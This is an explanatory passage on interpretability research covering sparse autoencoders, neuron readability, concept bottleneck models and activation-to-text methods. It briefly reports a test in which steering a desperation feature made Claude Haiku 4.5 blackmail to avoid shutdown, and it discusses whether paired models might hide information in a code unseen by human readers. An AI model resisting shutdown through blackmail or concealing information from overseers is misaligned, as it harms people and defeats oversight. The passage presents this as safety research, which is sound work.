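ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrices W_enc and W_dec and the vectors b_enc and b_dec hold the numbers that training adjusts. Each column of W_dec is a direction with length 1, and this direction is what researchers call a feature. The decoder multiplies each feature by its value in f and adds up the results. Training minimises

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

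The loss combines the reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty, which makes the SAE use few features for each token. The number λ sets the balance between them.

Suppose the activation has two numbers and the SAE has three features. To keep the arithmetic short, let b_dec be zero. For the activation (3, 4), the encoder might compute:

| Feature | Direction | Encoder's calculation | Value after ReLU |
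|---|---|---|---|
| "French text" | (1, 0) | 3 − 4 = −1 | 0 |
| "computer code" | (0, 1) | −2 × 3 + 4 = −2 | 0 |
| "bridges" | (0.6, 0.8) | 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 − 20 = 5 | 5 |

The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which matches the activation exactly. Adding 3 times "French text" to 4 times "computer code" would give the same result. With λ = 0.1, however, the penalty for that mixture is 0.7, compared with 0.5 for "bridges" alone. The penalty therefore leads the SAE to represent the activation as one concept instead of a mixture of two.

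It also slightly distorts the result. The loss falls a little further, to 0.4975, if the value of "bridges" drops from 5 to 4.95, so this type of SAE tends to underestimate how strongly features are present. Many newer SAEs limit the number of active features directly, for example by keeping only the k largest values.

A low loss doesn't guarantee that the network uses these features. The penalty is based on a guess about how networks store concepts, and the SAE will return a dictionary even if that guess is wrong.

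### Labels for features

An SAE may have millions of features, so other language models usually label them. A labelling model reads the passages where a feature is most active, and often the output words the feature makes more likely, then writes a short description such as "references to bridges".

Researchers then score the label by how well it predicts the feature's activity. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) developed one such test in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. A model that sees only the label and a new passage guesses how active the neuron is at each token, and the score measures how closely the guesses match the real values. In a simpler test, a judge uses the label to decide whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. This is easy if the passages where the feature is inactive are chosen at random, since even a vague label like "colours"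 will distinguish passages about green things from most other text. Labels for SAE features can also score highly when the SAE was trained on a network with random weights, which has learned no concepts.

A label can predict when a feature is active and still be a poor guide to what the feature does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives the example of two features, from a relative of the SAE, that both respond to "green" and favour green-related words. When Anthropic's researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second did nothing. The second feature concerns the codes that programmers use for colours. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

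To see how common this problem is, they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. Only one feature in each group changed the answer to a given question. The model Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates, on a scale where 0 is perfect and random ranking would average 0.5. It scored 0.457 when it saw only the passages that most activated each feature. Adding the output words each feature favoured barely helped (0.446), while adding the later features that each candidate feeds into lowered the score to 0.355. Ten groups is a small sample, but the labels in it were nearly useless for predicting effects.

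Features that look similar can have different effects, and the difference can matter for safety. In a test scenario where a model can avoid shutdown through blackmail, strengthening one feature related to desperation made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail, but strengthening similar-looking ones did not. The effective feature fed into features about acting on desperation, while the others fed into features about discussing it. In their survey of automatic labels, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) report growing demand for causal tests like this.

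Another problem is that even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. Another issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an SAE that works on the average activation over a whole message. In one test, a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary SAE's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the averaged SAE's strongest feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A judge preferred the averaged features as a full description of a message 77% of the time. But the right message could be picked out of ten using the averaged features only 74% of the time, compared with 95% for ordinary features, which often include specific phrases.

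### Do the features help?

Early results were encouraging. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a small language model with a single layer and had a person rate neurons and features on a scale from 0 to 14. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, then extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model. *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*, a summary of that work, notes that the features respond to a concept across languages and in both text and images. When Templeton and colleagues strongly amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model claimed to be the bridge.

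These results show that an SAE can find features that people recognise and that affect the output, but not that its dictionary is complete. The reconstructions in *Scaling Monosemanticity* accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs were better than simpler tools at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request it had not been trained on. The best single SAE feature did much worse. A probe using about 20 SAE features could match the linear probe on familiar kinds of request but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than one trained on the raw activations,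 so the reconstructions had lost information that mattered for the task.

*AxBench* (2025), by Wu, Arora and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion with hundreds of concepts in two language models. The most accurate way to detect a concept was to take the difference between the average activations of texts with and without it, which is also a common way to compute a CAV. Asking in the prompt worked best for making a model write about a concept. SAEs were not competitive at either task, even though the concepts came from the labels of SAE features.

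Poor feature choices may explain part of the steering result, as the "green" example suggests. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, separated features that recognise a concept in the input from features that influence the output. Discarding features with little influence on the output made SAE steering two to three times as effective, which brought it close to methods that train on labelled examples.

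Both comparisons also gave the rival methods labelled examples, which an SAE is meant to do without. A probe for harmful intent needs examples already labelled as harmful, so it can't reveal a concept that nobody suspected. The negative results are therefore strong evidence against using SAEs to detect known concepts, but weaker evidence against using them to search for unknown ones. However, the results do undermine the hope that SAE features are the model's own units, because a dictionary of those units should not lose information about harmful intent that a simple probe can read.

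Google DeepMind's team has since moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving specific safety problems directly, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic, where the main aim had been to decompose models into interpretable components. Lindsey's reasons mostly concern urgency, such as the growing amount of reasoning that models do without writing it down, so the change is not a judgment on how well SAEs work.

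### Are neurons readable after all?

Much of the appeal of SAEs comes from the belief that individual neurons are too tangled to interpret. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this belief is based on misread evidence. Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, had helped find the original examples of superposition in Inception v1. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim That AI Models May Be Easier to Understand* (2026), Cammarata now says that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape found in both.

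Cammarata attributes the rest of the confusion to the network's design. When Cammarata's team first studied Inception v1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. After later improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret. An older paper, *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, similarly describes a change to language models that raised the share of neurons with a quick, clear interpretation from 35% to 60%, though it may have made other features harder to find.

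Cammarata treats the positive and negative values of each neuron in Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, separately and calls them poles. In preliminary audits, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Much of what looked like a jumble came from what Cammarata calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron's job branches out during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

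That example also shows how much the 90% figure depends on judgement. Someone who watched the neuron grow will see one job with offshoots, while someone who sees only the finished neuron may see two jobs. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure changes with the definition of "one thing" and with how many weak activations one includes, and treats it as a rough indication. His figure can't be compared directly with the median score of 0 that Bricken and colleagues gave to neurons, because the model, tools and criteria all differ.

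A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reported more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons, or "experts". Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron values to zero increased the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons. Using a neuron's description, a judge could distinguish passages where it was active from random text with 95% accuracy. When a neuron was removed, substituting values simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The repair test is more demanding because the simulated neuron has to replace the real one inside the model.

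inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked whether the sparsity result holds in other models. In 23 open models, the post measured how many neurons a model has to keep for each token if its loss may rise by at most 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the larger model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. For the model that Tigges and colleagues used, the share was 12% after including an "expert" that handles every token, which they had left untouched.

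A list of 286,000 neurons is too long for a person to read as an explanation, even if every neuron has a clear label. SAEs were meant to shorten such lists, and those in *Scaling Monosemanticity* used fewer than 300 features per token on average. But this comparison overstates their advantage, because those features covered only one layer and left part of the activation unexplained.

Whether a neuron has one meaning also depends on whether one looks at its input or its output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that is active when a prompt concerns either John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, or the Gospel writer John. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, but its output is simple because it makes the word "John" more likely in both cases. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts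 at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were still distributed, since making a model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks similar to those on which SAEs had performed poorly. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than keyword search but, like SAEs, usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. However, neurons need no second network that might distort what the model is doing.

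A model could have readable neurons and still use superposition elsewhere. Each layer of a language model adds its results to a running total called the residual stream, from which later layers read. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in this stream, where there is much more need for compression, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If so, an analyst could read the neurons directly but might still need something like an SAE for the stream, where Templeton and colleagues applied theirs.

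Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition either. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a network may store its features at right angles to each other but not along its neurons. For example, two neurons can store features with the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) without interference, yet each neuron responds to both features.

Several researchers thought Cammarata's essay promised too much. Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far. The 90% figure still comes from the essay's own audits, and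 inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test it.

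## Can a model be built to decide through named concepts?

The methods so far look for concepts in a network that nobody trained to use them. In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), the designers choose the concepts first. They train one part of the model to predict these concepts from the input, and the other part computes its answer only from those predictions. A user can read the predictions behind an answer and change any that look wrong.

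### From input to concepts to answer

Researchers built models of this kind for faces and animals in 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the idea with a simple recipe for converting a network: resize one layer so that it has one neuron per concept, and train each neuron to match its concept. The model is then

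ŷ = f(g(x))

where g turns the input x into concept scores ĉ, and f turns the scores into the answer ŷ. Every training example needs labels for the concepts as well as the answer. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts:

- **Independent:** g learns to predict the concepts, and f separately learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels.
- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, so it can adapt to their errors.
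- **Joint:** both learn at once, by minimising

  loss = error in the answer + λ × (sum of the errors in the concepts)

With a small λ, joint training mostly pursues the right answer. With λ = 0, the model is an ordinary network.

Suppose a model grades arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3 using two concepts, each with a score between 0 and 1:

grade = 0.2 + 1.5 × (narrowed joint space) + 1.0 × (bone spur)

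For one X-ray, g returns 0.9 for the narrowed space and 0.8 for the spur, so the grade is 0.2 + 1.35 + 0.8 = 2.35. If a radiologist recognises that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image, they can set its score to 0, which lowers the grade to 1.55. This correction requires no retraining, and the drop shows that the spur had added 0.8 to the grade.

Koh and colleagues tested CBMs on 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten concepts that radiologists use for grading, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. The knee errors below are root mean square errors on the scale from 0 to 3:

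| Model | Error in knee grade | Bird species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential CBM | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint CBM | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, but it reduced accuracy on the bird task by two to seven percentage points. Correcting two concepts reduced the knee error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did best once all ten concepts were correct, because its f, the part that predicts the output from the concepts, had learned from true concept labels.

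These corrections were simulations that used the dataset's labels, so they don't show how well a radiologist would work with the model. Corrections also didn't always help. When Koh and colleagues lowered λ to 0.01 in a joint knee model, replacing its concept scores with the true values made its grades slightly less accurate.

### How concept scores leak

A concept label is often just 1 or 0, but a score can take any value in between. Suppose a score above 0.5 counts as "bone spur present". Joint training could then produce scores of 0.7 for spurs in mild cases and 0.95 in severe ones. The model would identify every spur correctly, but f could also use a cutoff of 0.9 to separate mild cases from severe ones. The score would then contain information about the answer that the name "bone spur" doesn't cover, and researchers call this leakage.

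Leakage makes the explanation misleading because a reader will attribute to the spur a difference that may come from anything else in the image. It also makes corrections unreliable. If a radiologist confirms the spur in a mild case by raising its score from 0.7 to 1, the grade changes to severe, even though the model had already identified the spur correctly.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested for leakage by training knee models with only one concept each. If a concept's score contains only information about that concept, such a model should do about as well as one given the true label. Models given the true label had errors of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. A single score could therefore contain most of the information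 the model used.

Sequential training doesn't solve this problem, even though g never sees the answers. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They trained g on the concepts "is a four" and "is a five", using handwritten digits that included no fours or fives. They then froze g and trained f to tell odd digits from even ones. Since both concepts were false for every picture, f should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69%. A classifier's score depends on how far an input lies from its decision boundary, so different digits can get different low scores for "is a four", and f can use those differences.

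Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In an artificial dataset, Mahinpei and colleagues made the answer depend on three unrelated concepts but gave the model labels for only two. A network given the two true labels reached an AUC of 0.875 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination), while a joint CBM reached 0.999. Each of the CBM's two concept scores also predicted the missing concept, with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding a spare neuron for the missing concept didn't solve the problem, because the neuron didn't consistently learn it.

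### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with information theory. The mutual information I(a; b) is the amount by which knowing a reduces uncertainty about b, and the entropy H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer y. For a concept with true label c and score ĉ,

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

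If there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer, and the true label removes 0.3 bits while the score removes 0.7, the leakage is 0.4 bits. A second measure uses the same idea to detect extra information that the scores contain about each other.

Leakage can be present even when accuracy is high. Parisini and colleagues compared two models that were 99.3% and 99.5% accurate on the concepts and 99.0% and 99.1% accurate on the answer. When they replaced all the concept scores with true values, the first model did as well as a final step trained on true labels, but the second did 30 percentage points worse. The leakage measures differed between the two models. Across eight datasets, the correlation between leakage about the answer and the accuracy lost in this way was between 0.49 and 0.84.

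### What it costs to stop leakage

The simplest fix is to round each score to 0 or 1 before f receives it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tried this on artificial data in which the concepts had nothing to do with the answer, and accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should. But rounding treats a spur that is 51% likely the same as one that is certain, so the paper runs the concept predictor several times with random units switched off and averages the rounded predictions. This improved accuracy when concepts were ambiguous. Rounded scores can still carry unintended information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a surprising amount about simple images.

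Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage comes from the standard training loss, which rewards a score for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. They add a penalty that pulls each score towards a fixed value, +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. This discourages variation around those values, which can carry leaked information.

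They tested this on computer-generated scenes in which the model had to name an object's shape. The concept list left out the floor and wall colours, but an ordinary CBM's scores still removed 18.1% of the uncertainty about those colours, beyond what the listed concepts revealed. The strongest penalty on this leaked information reduced it to zero, but accuracy on the shape fell from 100% to 30.1%. The ordinary model's perfect accuracy therefore depended on information outside its named concepts. On bird photographs the penalty had a smaller effect, reducing the leaked information from 3.8% to 2.4% and accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5%.

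*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) instead argues for allowing leakage, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete and a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. The paper proposes adding a term to the training loss that measures the error in the answer after all the concepts are set to their true values. This trains f to make good use of corrections.

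One test used the bird photographs with only 22 concepts and added 500 unlabelled neurons to the bottleneck. This model identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independent CBM with the same 22 concepts. Corrections made it more accurate still, but they had little effect on similar models trained without the extra term. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights that each model used for a species. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five, nearly as many as two independent CBMs with different random starting points (4.45). Without the extra term, only 2.01 were the same.

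This is good evidence that correction can work despite leakage, but the case for the explanations is weaker. Hundreds of small weights can together outweigh five large ones, and most of the 26 extra points of accuracy probably come from information outside the 22 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is partial and replies that no model can fully explain its answers with an incomplete list of concepts. But a model without leakage bases its answer only on the listed concepts, even when the answer is wrong, and an auditor may prefer that to higher accuracy.

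### Concept embeddings and language models

Concept embedding models, which date from 2022, recover accuracy by replacing each concept's single number with a vector. As Parisini and colleagues describe them, the network computes two vectors for each concept, one for its presence and one for its absence, and f reads a mixture:

mixture = ĉ × (presence vector) + (1 − ĉ) × (absence vector)

If the vectors are (2, 1) and (0, 3) and the score is 0.75, the mixture is (1.5, 1.5). A person who confirms the concept sets the score to 1, and f receives (2, 1) instead. Training includes random corrections like this, so f learns to respond to them. These models often match ordinary networks in accuracy. But both vectors are computed from the input and can contain much more than the concept. Parisini and colleagues found that this extra information was the main source of the accuracy. They also found that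 models with more of this leakage can respond better to correction, so a good response is not evidence that a model's explanations are complete.

Researchers have also built bottlenecks into language models, as Sun and colleagues did in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025). The method classifies text much as it classifies birds. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) classified news articles using their abstracts and photographs. The language model Claude 4.5 Sonnet proposed the concepts, and other models scored them, so nobody had to label them by hand. A joint CBM was 98.1% accurate, compared with 98.5% for a similar network without a bottleneck. The concepts it predicted poorly also leaked the most about the answer. Moreau and colleagues then added a version of Parisini and colleagues' measure to the training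 loss and made the final layer more flexible. They report that the resulting model balanced accuracy and leakage better than the methods they compared it with.

Generating text this way is harder because a list of topics and tones barely narrows down the next word. A text generator therefore needs some way to carry information outside its named concepts, like the 500 unlabelled neurons in the bird model.

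### Adding a bottleneck to a finished network

Developers can build a post hoc CBM without retraining the whole network or labelling concepts for the task. They freeze the network, train a projection from its activations to concept scores, and then train a new classifier that uses only those scores. The concept labels can come from another dataset that already has them, or from another model. In label-free CBMs, as in LAD, a language model lists the concepts and CLIP scores them.

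Developers usually judge these models by their accuracy, but *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is a poor test. On photographs from 100 classes, models that used random directions in place of concept directions became more accurate as more random directions were added. Post hoc CBMs with real concepts were only marginally more accurate than random ones of the same size.

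A classifier can work with meaningless scores because enough of them together contain all the information in the activation. Suppose an activation has two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and two random "concepts" have the scores s₁ = 2a₁ + a₂ and s₂ = a₁ − a₂. The classifier can recover a₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/3 and a₂ = (s₁ − 2s₂)/3, and then do whatever the network's own final layer did. Real activations have many more numbers but tend to vary in far fewer independent ways than that, so a moderate number of scores may be enough.

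Schmalwasser and colleagues then tested the concepts directly on Elements, the artificial images whose true concepts are known. The task was to sort single objects into 36 classes. They measured accuracy first with the classifier each model had learned, then with a fixed rule that is right whenever each concept score measures the concept it is named after.

| Source of the concept labels | Concepts right | Answers right, learned classifier | Answers right, fixed rule |
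|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 (an image model) | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO (an object detector) | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned classifiers were almost perfect in every row, even where the concepts were badly wrong. With Grounding DINO's labels, the fixed rule barely beat the roughly 3% expected from guessing. The 85% concept accuracy is misleading, probably because most concepts are absent from any one picture, so a model that rarely detects anything is usually right.

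Random errors in the labels did little harm because they cancelled out during training, but the projection learns systematic errors. If a labelling model marks a boat as present whenever there is water, for example, the projection will learn to detect water under the label "boat". Grounding DINO's errors on Elements were systematic, since they correlated with the network's activations.

The shapes in Elements look nothing like the photographs these labelling models learned from, so the failures may be milder on ordinary images. The result for random directions doesn't have this limitation. To check concepts learned from another dataset, Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell that dataset from the task's own images. The more easily the classifier separates the two, the less the concept scores should be trusted. This measure needs no concept labels for the task, and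 on Elements it had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the actual concept errors.

### Does "leg colour" depend on the legs?

The last step of a CBM is faithful by construction, provided that nothing bypasses the bottleneck, because f computes the answer from the scores alone. CBMs have a reputation for being faithful as a whole, but g is an ordinary neural network, and its score for "leg colour" may depend on something other than the legs.

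Margeloiu and colleagues made heatmaps for bird concepts. The heatmap for "wing pattern" highlighted the entire bird, and the one for "leg color" did not highlight the legs, even in independent CBMs. Heatmaps are weak evidence, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing ones may not suit this purpose. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes a more direct test, in which Raman and colleagues covered the part of an image that showed a concept. The models still produced scores for the covered concept.

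The bird labels make such shortcuts easy. To remove noise, Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attributes in the training data. A network can therefore recognise the species from the head and infer the leg colour from the species. The explanation would then reverse the actual order, because the model would have identified the species first and derived the attributes from it.

A bottleneck can still discourage some shortcuts. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, and the joint CBM misclassified 48.2%. Species with different backgrounds share attributes such as black wings, so the background was less useful for predicting an attribute than for predicting a species. But an error rate of 48% suggests the backgrounds still had a large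 effect.

### Contributions that add up exactly

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, make both steps traceable, though they give up the fixed list of concepts. Their image classifier uses B-cos layers, which have no constant terms. For any particular input, each layer's effect is the same as multiplying by a matrix, so a whole chain of layers also amounts to one matrix. Between two layers they insert a sparse autoencoder, and the later layers receive only its reconstruction. Each class score is then an exact sum over the autoencoder's concepts:

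class score = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₘuₘ

Here u is how strongly a concept is present, and w is its weight for this picture. If "wheel" has strength 2 and weight 1.5, and "yellow" has strength 1 and weight 0.5, they contribute 3 and 0.5, for a total score of 3.5. The method also divides each concept's strength exactly among the image's pixels, whereas ordinary heatmaps only approximate this division. In one photograph of a school bus, the colour yellow contributed 4.3% of the score for "school bus".

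This lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, by less than three percentage points compared with the same B-cos networks without autoencoders. In a study, 38 volunteers rated the concepts as much easier to interpret than the networks' original channels. The sums can also help explain mistakes. When a model mistook a basketball picture for volleyball, concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs had contributed to the scores for both sports.

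An exact sum doesn't predict what would happen if a concept were missing, because the weights depend on the picture. Removing "yellow" could also change the weight of "wheel". Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore deleted concepts in order of their contributions, and found that the class score fell faster than when they ordered the deletions by earlier measures of importance. This supports the ranking of the concepts, but doesn't show that the size of a contribution predicts exactly how much the score would change if that concept were removed.

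The concepts also come without names, so someone has to interpret them afterwards. An automatic tool used by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues labelled the concept for limbs "flexible".

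## Can a language model's internal state be put into words?

Sparse autoencoders and concept bottlenecks describe an activation with a fixed list of concepts, which somebody has to name before or after training. A sentence can express more than a list can, including relations between concepts, as in "the user wants an odd number, but even numbers earn a reward". Several groups have therefore trained language models to take an activation as input and write about it in ordinary English.

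### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made oracles for four models by fine-tuning a copy of each one. The oracle's prompt contains a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and one or more placeholder tokens. After the second layer, the method adds an activation v from the original model to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder:

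h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The formula rescales v to ‖h‖, the length of h, before adding it to h. If h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 2), then h′ is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). The oracle's remaining layers then use h′ to produce an answer.

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples of three kinds:

- **Hidden instructions:** the original model has been told to behave in some way, such as talking like a pirate, and the question concerns its behaviour.
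- **Classification:** the question has a yes-or-no answer that an existing dataset supplies, such as whether a film review is positive.
- **Nearby text:** the oracle has to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activation.

In all three, the correct answer comes from the text around the activation. Nobody can supply the correct answer to "Why did the model really refuse?", so an oracle has to generalise from easy questions to the ones auditors care about most.

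Activation oracles can sometimes put a model's internal state into words. Karvonen and colleagues tested them on models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, although they had not been trained on activations from fine-tuned models. The best earlier method that reads a model's internals named it 4% of the time. But oracles often guess wrongly, because their training doesn't teach them to express uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) improved the training data and gave oracles activations from more layers, which made them more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

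### From activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into text and the text back into an activation. Its training rewards text from which the original activation can be recovered, so it doesn't need examples with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Slava Chalnev independently arrived at a similar design in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, starting from the problem that no dataset pairs activations with descriptions.

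An NLA consists of two language models, both made from the model under study:

- **The activation verbalizer (AV)** is a full copy. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector, and the activation a takes the place of one token in that prompt. The verbalizer then writes an explanation z, usually four or five short passages.
- **The activation reconstructor (AR)** is a copy that stops at the layer a came from. It reads z, and a final linear step converts its last activation into an estimate of a.

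An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation from a late layer in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start. They cut off texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize the features a language model would most need to predict what came next. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations at the cuts, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. Opus 4.5 was given only the texts, so its summaries were guesses about what the activations contained.

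The main stage of training then minimises the reconstruction loss:

L = average of ‖a − AR(z)‖²

The average covers many activations, all scaled to length 1, and the explanations the verbalizer writes for them. Suppose an activation a is (0.6, 0.8). If the reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.6) from the explanation, the error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If it produces (1, 0), the error is 0.4² + 0.8² = 0.8.

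The reconstructor outputs numbers, so it can learn from these errors by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because a gradient can't pass through its choice of words. In the open-model version, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and each receives the reward −‖a − AR(z)‖². Training makes the explanations with above-average rewards more likely. In the example, the rewards are −0.08 and −0.8, so the first explanation becomes more likely. A further penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from how it wrote after the warm start. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved.

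Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖a − ā‖²)

where ā is the mean activation. An NLA that always returned the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.5 and the NLA's average error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The Anthropic NLAs typically reached 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

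Training and running a verbalizer takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Once trained, the verbalizer may write about 500 tokens to explain the activation at a single token, so analysts usually read only parts of a long transcript.

### What do the explanations get right?

The loss doesn't require an explanation to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the content separately, using five tests in which they could predict what the activation should contain. In one, the text hinted at traits of the user, such as their occupation. In another, about thirty multiple-choice questions each had a mark beside one option, and the researchers checked whether the explanation correctly described the mark as a sign of right or wrong answers.

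For all three Claude models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied, scores improved as reconstruction improved, although some gains were small. For example, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on a classification test. The researchers point out that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tests. The scores therefore show that the explanations contain real information, but not that an auditor needs an NLA to get it.

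The verbalizer and reconstructor might also have developed a hidden code, in which the order of the passages or an odd choice of words carried information that a human reader would miss. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their passages or translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Summarising each explanation in two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but a summary removes ordinary content too. These results are good evidence against a code in the layout or exact wording, but they can't rule out a code in the meanings. For example, if the pair used "Korean" to stand for "Japanese", a French translation would preserve the substitution.

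Many claims in the explanations are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims against the texts it was run on. The texts supported about 64% of claims about general themes, 28% of claims that named a person, place or other entity, and 24% of claims about details. For example, the NLA correctly identified the subject of a passage about Korean historical records but referred to a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. These figures cover only claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text. Claims about the model's reasoning could be wrong more or less often.

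### Changing a reward into a penalty

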